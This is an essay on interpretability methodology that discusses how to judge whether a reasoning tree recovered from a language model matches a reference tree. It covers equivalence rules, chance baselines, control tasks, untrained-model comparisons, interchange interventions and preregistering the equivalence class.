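One of the false positives that Liu and colleagues discuss is a mistake in the reference. The exercise is an inequality between sums over j from 1 to n, with j as a factor in one sum and a divisor in another. The reference statement starts j at 0 instead. For n = 1, it becomes (a₁b₁)² ≤ 0, because Lean defines division by zero as 0. This is false unless a₁ or b₁ is 0.

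The model's translation uses j + 1 and is correct, but the reference is wrong. The search raised the similarity between them from 0.51 to 0.81, which counts as an error because the two statements aren't equivalent. No equivalence rule can fix a wrong reference, including a reference tree with a wrong step.

Human judges can also use a narrower idea of sameness than logicians do. One problem in the GTED study was to find the remainder when 239 + 174 + 83 marbles are divided into piles of ten. The model's translation was logically equivalent to the reference but declared three variables it never used. BEq accepted it, while the experts rejected it because the extra variables could confuse a reader. Which verdict is right depends on what the score is for, so a study that reports agreement with human judges should also report what the judges were asked.

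### Database queries

Researchers who train models to write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, usually compare queries in one of two ways. One is to run both and compare the results. Suppose the task is to list all customers in Oslo who are over 60, and the model forgets the age condition. If every Oslo customer in the test database is over 60, the wrong query gets full marks. Comparing two calculations by their answer to a single problem has the same weakness.

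The other way is to compare the queries part by part. A scorer can ignore the order of the conditions but still reject a correct query that expresses a condition differently, such as "not 60 or under" instead of "over 60". Rules that rewrite the query's tree can convert both to the same form, but some of these rules don't always hold. For example, counting a table's rows gives the same number as counting the entries in one column only if that column has no blanks. The scorer has to check the database's structure before applying this rule, just as it has to know the number type before regrouping a sum.

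### Expressions that return from a word problem

Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, used an equivalence rule that covers all of school algebra. One language model turned an arithmetic expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols, and a second model had to recover the expression from the word problem alone. They tested every pairing of 16 models on 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations.

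To decide whether the returned expression $\hat e$ equals the original $e$, they used SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to check whether

$$\hat e-e$$

simplifies to 0. This accepts swaps and regroupings, but also much more. In one case, the original was (E − H) − H and the second model returned E − (H + H). No sequence of swaps and regroupings connects these, because subtraction has neither law, but they have the same monotonic tree. SymPy also accepted D − 1 + D + C for D − (1 − (D + C)).

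The leaves are mostly letters, so the two expressions have to agree for all values, not just one set of numbers. Even so, an expression can lose some of its steps and still pass. One of the originals was G + 3 + 7 − 7, about a soccer team that scores seven goals and then gives up seven. If the second model had returned G + 3, it would have got full marks despite leaving out both events. SymPy also cancels the B in (A × B)/B, so the expression counts as equal to A, even though it is undefined when B is 0.

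This rule suits a study of whether mathematical content survives translation, but it would be far too wide for a study of how a model calculates. The best pairing, in which GPT-5 wrote the word problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro read them, recovered 92.9% of the expressions. Suau and colleagues don't report how many correct answers would have failed a stricter rule, so the rule's effect on the scores is unknown.

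Their method needs expressions with a canonical form, so that a program can prove any two correct answers equal. Propositional logic also meets this requirement, and they repeated the experiment there with logical equivalence as the test. They note that the method doesn't extend directly to tasks like planning, where two correct plans may have nothing in common except that both work.

The shape of the tree still affected the results, even though the scorer ignored harmless differences in shape. Among expressions of the same depth, those with more operations nested on the right were harder to communicate. With four operations and a depth of four, accuracy ranged from 31% to 53% across shapes. The expressions of different shapes weren't equivalent, so this doesn't show that a model does better with one grouping of a sum than with another. A direct test would give the models several equivalent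 expressions.

### From written trees to recovered ones

SymPy and Lean need a complete expression, so, like any exact check, they can't give partial credit to a noisy recovered tree. If a probe finds seven of the eight numbers in a sum, a symbolic check gives the recovered tree a zero, the same score a random tree would get.

EntailmentBank's node pairing works better when there are gaps, because two sets of leaves can overlap even if one leaf is missing. Its strict comparison of premises is less suitable, since one misplaced fact can make several steps fail. Researchers could keep the pairing and report the overlap as partial credit.

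Roy and Roth's pairs of numbers may be even more useful. A probe could predict the operation that joins each pair without first building a tree. Regrouping a sum doesn't change any of these labels, but confusing (a×b)+(c×d) with (a×c)+(b×d) changes four of the six. If the probe gets one number wrong, the error affects only the pairs that include that number. For subtraction, the label also has to record which number comes first, and the researchers would have to convert the reference to a monotonic tree.

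Suau and colleagues' method of attributing failures is harder to transfer. A round trip can fail because of the model that wrote the word problem or the model that read it, so they had all 16 models read each problem. If at least one recovered the original expression, the problem must have contained the necessary information, and they attributed the failure to the reader. If none did, they attributed it to the writer, as they did for 73.6% of failures. To see whether the readers gave the same wrong expression, they counted equivalent answers as the same vote.

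In a study of recovered trees, a mismatch can similarly come from the model or from the probe. Several probes could vote as the readers did in the round-trip study, with equivalent trees counting as agreement. But those readers never saw the original expression, while a probe usually learns from the reference trees. If one probe out of many finds the reference tree, it may only have learned what such trees look like. The researchers would need to run the same probes on an untrained copy of the model to see how often this happens.

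Agreement with human experts can't be used to test recovery either, because experts can judge whether two formal statements mean the same but can't tell from a model's activations which tree is right. Researchers can still test the scorer separately on written trees. They could make copies of each reference tree with swapped operands, regrouped steps, a wrong operator or a missing leaf, then check that the scorer deducts marks for the errors but not for changes the declared rule allows. They should use a separate set of problems to choose any cut-off.

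## What a match up to equivalence shows about a model

Even when a scorer treats every harmless change correctly, its high scores can mean little, because the more trees it accepts, the more likely a recovered tree is to match by chance.

Suppose the reference tree for (a+b+c) × (d−e) is ((a+b)+c) × (d−e), and we already know which five numbers and four operators the model uses, but not their arrangement. Five leaves in a fixed order can be grouped in 14 ways. The leaves can be ordered in 120 ways, and the two plus signs, multiplication sign and minus sign can be placed on the four inner nodes in 12 ways. That makes 14 × 120 × 12 = 20,160 possible trees.

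Under swaps and regrouping, a+b+c has 12 trees, the multiplication has two orders and the subtraction has one, so the class has 24 trees. A tree drawn uniformly at random from the 20,160 possible trees has a 1 in 840 chance of being in the class and a 1 in 20,160 chance of matching the reference tree exactly.

A plain sum of five terms has 14 × 120 = 1,680 trees, all of them equivalent, so a match shows nothing about the arrangement. If half the problems in a benchmark are plain sums and half are like the first example, random trees score just over 50% on average.

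An exact match is stronger evidence than a class match only for the narrow claim that the model uses the reference tree itself. Suppose instead that the claim is only that the model uses some member of the class, with all 24 equally likely. If recovery is accurate, the chance of an exact match is 1 in 24 when the claim is true and 1 in 20,160 when the tree is random. The ratio is 840, the same as for a class match, so an exact match is no stronger evidence for this broader claim. Exact matching also misses 23 of the 24 correct arrangements.

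### Why uniform chance is a crude baseline

Random trees are so easy to beat that a result can be statistically significant even when most of the recovered trees are wrong. If a study recovers trees for 100 problems like (a+b+c) × (d−e) and only three match, random trees would match three or more about once in 4,000 attempts at all 100 problems.

Recovery methods also don't draw trees uniformly. Suppose a method picks up only the order of the prompt's numbers and operators from the model, then places brackets at random. Two of the 14 trees it can produce are in the class, so it matches one time in 7. If it also picks up the prompt's brackets, it matches every time, whether or not the model has calculated anything.

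| Where the tree comes from | Possible trees | Trees in the class | Chance of a class match | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrangement of the leaves and operators | 20,160 | 24 | 1 in 840 | 1 in 20,160 |
| Random brackets, with symbols in prompt order | 14 | 2 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 14 |
| The reference tree with its leaves shuffled | 120 | 6 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 120 |
| Any arrangement of a plain five-term sum | 1,680 | 1,680 | Certain | 1 in 1,680 |

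A better baseline applies the same recovery method to something that can't contain the reasoning. The three main ways to do this are to change the labels, the model or the reference trees.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses control tasks, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can succeed on a control task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

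They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

The second control task is closer to tree recovery. The real task was to find each word's parent in a grammatical tree. In the control version, each word had a fixed random rule that linked it to itself, the first word or the last word. The simplest probe found 89.0% of the real links and 82.4% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random links (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

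For reasoning trees, a control could give each number or statement a fixed random height. It may also need to account for position, since a probe can often predict an item's role from its place in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two such controls for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from written reasoning will succeed. One gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can score well from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, so their predictions relied on more than position.

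Control tasks drew criticism soon after they appeared. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed random label makes the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which accounts for the effort needed to reach a given accuracy.

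*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The usual argument for selectivity assumes that a model's internal states can't help a probe predict random labels, which may be false. Control tasks are still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them without these objections. They can help detect a probe that memorises, but I would not rest a claim about reasoning trees on selectivity alone.

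### Untrained models and shuffled references

The second kind of baseline keeps the labels and replaces the model with an untrained copy, as MechanisticProbe's normalised score does. One copy may be unusually easy or hard to probe, so it is better to use several. If $B$ is the number of copies, $T_{\text{obs}}$ the trained model's score and $T_b$ the score of copy $b$, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

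is the p-value for the hypothesis that the trained model is no different from the untrained ones. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under 5%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this formula and shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Probes used BERT's internal states to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 untrained copies of BERT at any layer. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the untrained copies. Probes can do well on untrained copies because much of the information is already in the input tokens and survives a pass through layers with random weights.

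The same is probably true of reasoning trees, because a prompt contains the numbers, the operators and often the brackets. A useful variant keeps the trained token vectors and randomises only the layers above them, which shows what those layers add. Other interpretability scores have similar problems. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic ratings of how well features can be explained were similar for trained and randomised models.

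The third kind of baseline shuffles the reference trees and leaves the recovered trees unchanged. A study of gene networks, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), does this with its reference network, rewiring it 999 times while preserving each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links. It counts how often a rewired network scores at least as well as the original. For reasoning trees, we could keep each reference tree's shape and operators and shuffle its leaves.

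For (a+b+c) × (d−e), 6 of the 120 leaf orders give an equivalent tree, so even a perfect recovered tree would match one shuffled reference in 20. A convincing result therefore needs many problems. For a plain sum, every shuffled reference matches, so the baseline is 100% and a match provides no evidence about the model. We could also swap references between problems of the same size to test whether a recovered tree fits its own problem better than it fits the others.

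### Interventions need a baseline too

Testing a causal model with interchange interventions requires an alignment map, which translates the network's internal state into the causal model's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for it. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states, so a powerful enough map can recover the input from the state and substitute whatever state produces the required answer.

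The problem also arises in practice. In one experiment, language models had to name the person who receives something in sentences about two people. Complex maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps, which Pîslar and colleagues used, came close to perfect accuracy only on the trained model. These accuracies were measured on test examples that weren't used to learn the maps, although the proof doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs.

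A match can therefore be easy to get because the equivalence class is wide or because the map is flexible. With a flexible enough map, all three ways of starting a+b+c would pass. The obvious precaution is to choose a simple map in advance and run the same search on untrained copies of the model.

### A two-stage test

A study can first test whether a model uses some member of the class, and then which member it uses.

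In the first stage, before recovering any trees, the researchers declare the equivalence rule, such as the one that gives the 24 trees above, and fix the recovery method, the baselines and the score that would count as success. They then recover a tree for each problem, count how many are in the equivalence class, and compare that count with the counts for untrained copies of the model and for shuffled references under the same rule.

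If the model passes, the second stage tests which tree in the class it uses. The 24 trees form three groups of eight, according to whether a+b, a+c or b+c comes first. The trees within a group differ only in operand order, which interventions on partial results can't detect, so the experiment can at best narrow the class to eight trees.

Suppose the original problem is (2+3+4) × (6−1) = 45 and the second is (3+5+8) × (9−2) = 112. The first three numbers rise by 1, 2 and 4, so every combination of them changes the sum by a different amount. When the researchers copy part of the internal state from the second run into the first, the new answer indicates what that part holds:

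| What the copied state holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a+b | 60 |
| a+c | 70 |
| b+c | 75 |
| a+b+c | 80 |
| Only a, only b or only c | 50, 55 or 65 |
| d−e | 63 |
| The final answer | 112 |
| Nothing relevant | 45 |

As with GPT-2's sums, an answer of 60 could come from a state that stores a and b separately, so the researchers should also try swapping each one alone.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) used input pairs designed this way to separate three mechanisms by which language models look up related items in a prompt. One mechanism would produce the same output as a state that already held the answer, so confirming it required another experiment. In the arithmetic example, changing d − e from 5 to 7 prevents this confusion, because otherwise the sum and the final answer would both give 80.

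The score should exclude pairs on which the candidates agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that in the extreme case, where both runs use the same input, interchange intervention accuracy becomes ordinary accuracy.

A probe can't replace the second stage. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer on a three-input arithmetic problem, and it reached 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of inputs. Linear probes could read the partial results of the textbook solution from the model's internal states. But when they traced the route by which one input affected the answer, they found that it didn't carry those partial results. A tree built from the probes would have matched the textbook solution without showing how the model used that input.

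### When the member varies by input

The grouping may differ between problems, so the second stage should give a result for each problem where possible. Geiger and colleagues measured this kind of partial success on 1,000 inputs. They linked two inputs if swapping states between them worked in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every input was linked to every other. The causal model describes the network accurately within that group, though perhaps not outside it.

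Searching for the largest group favours results that arise by chance. It would be safer to use half of the swaps to assign problems to groupings and the other half to check the assignments. One could then report, for example, that the model adds a and b first on 60% of problems and b and c first on 15%, with the remaining 25% undetermined.

The undetermined share matters because interventions don't always give a clear answer. In a preregistered study using Qwen2.5-7B, Merin repeated work by Kudo and others, which had concluded that models don't work out partial results until they write their reasoning. None of his results showed the model working out the partial result before it wrote its reasoning, but the swap was inconclusive at the positions he tested. It would be wrong to count such a case for or against any member of the class.

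### Widening the class after seeing the trees

Suppose a recovered tree fails the declared rule, and the researchers find a reason to relax it. Each of the following rules accepts everything the previous one does:

| Rule | Trees accepted | Chance of a random match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1 in 20,160 |
| Allow swaps for + and × | 8 | 1 in 2,520 |
| Also allow regrouping for + | 24 | 1 in 840 |
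| Also ignore the order of a subtraction | 48 | 1 in 420 |
| Only require a, b and c on one side of the root, d and e on the other | 576 | 1 in 35 |

Researchers who try these rules in turn and stop at the first success have a 1 in 35 chance of accepting a random tree. This is true even if they stop at the third rule and report a chance of 1 in 840, because they would have tried the later rules if it had failed. The correct baseline is the chance under the widest rule they were prepared to use, and nobody can know afterwards which rule that was. In the extreme case, a rule could list all the recovered trees and give a score of 100%.

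*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes a similar argument for fixing numerical thresholds before an analysis, so that researchers can't quietly replace a claim that misses its threshold with a weaker one. For reasoning trees, the equivalence rule should also be fixed beforehand, since changing either the rule or the threshold can turn a failure into a success.

Researchers can still learn from failures. They may discover that a model rewrites d − e as d + (−e), a reasonable variation they hadn't considered. They should then report the original score, declare the wider equivalence class, recalculate the baselines under the new rule and test it on new problems.

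Declaring the class doesn't make it a good choice. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges that researchers can still choose a setup that favours the explanation they prefer, but readers can at least see the choice. *Position* (2026), an essay on causal claims in interpretability, goes further and asks researchers to test at least one core assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Here, researchers could report results with and without regrouping.

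### Reporting both scores

A study should report both the share of recovered trees that fall in the reference tree's equivalence class and the share that match the reference tree itself, each with its own baseline. It makes sense to sort the operands of commutative steps before computing the second share.

Suppose 70% of the recovered trees for (a+b+c) × (d−e) are in the equivalence class and 25% match the reference exactly. A method that uses only the order of symbols in the prompt would score about 14% and 7%. MechanisticProbe's formula rescales the two results against this baseline to 0.65 and 0.19.

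The gap suggests that the model usually combines the right things but often groups the sum differently from the reference. The model would seem to reason badly most of the time if only the lower score were reported, and readers might assume that it adds a and b first if they saw only the higher one. Reporting both also lets readers who don't accept regrouping as harmless use the lower score alone.

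Two high scores should be interpreted with some care if the probe learned from the reference trees, because it may reproduce the reference grouping whatever the model does. The second stage can test for this. Plain sums should be left out of the average class score because their class baseline is 100%, so rescaling would mean dividing by zero. The second stage can still show how the model groups them.

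### When several members fit equally well

The second stage may find more than one answer, even with perfect data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical operations so that they could check every possible explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested only two algorithms on it, and both matched perfectly under interchange interventions, fitting the network in 159 different ways between them.

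This was typical. In the experiments on network size, fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect fit, and larger networks had more fits. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Many of the fits place the same algorithm in different neurons, which doesn't matter for a reasoning tree. But the two algorithms have different partial results, which is a problem for anyone who wants to name one tree. Networks trained on several operations at once had fewer fits, and it's unclear how far the problem extends to large language models.

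One reply, made in *The Dead Salmons*, is that a study should then report the whole set of explanations that fit instead of an arbitrary member. Its example is a tiny network in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is "A or B". If we only look at outputs, explanations that use only A, only B, or both fit equally well. But if we set A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. Doing the same to B rules out the one that uses only A. Further experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly.

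The remaining explanations can still be useful. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) starts with 64 candidate explanations of small image-classifying networks and uses interventions to eliminate some of them. It stops when those left make the same prediction for every intervention in a stated range. If the true explanation is among the 64, any that remain will correctly predict the network's behaviour in that range.

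I find the reply convincing when all the surviving trees are in the declared class. If the evidence leaves open whether the model computes a+b or b+c first but rules out everything else, the study has shown that the model adds the three numbers and multiplies the total by d − e. This fully answers whether the model combines the right numbers with the right operations. If the survivors also include (a+b) × (d−e) + c, the study hasn't established a match, because this tree is outside the class and usually gives a different result.

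The reply is weaker if the question was which partial results the model produces, because "either a+b or b+c" leaves that question open. The study should report it as open, and should distinguish not knowing which grouping a model uses from having evidence that it uses both. In the tiny network, the extra interventions showed that both A and B were at work. A language model might also compute a+b and b+c in parallel, and then no single member of the class would describe it correctly.
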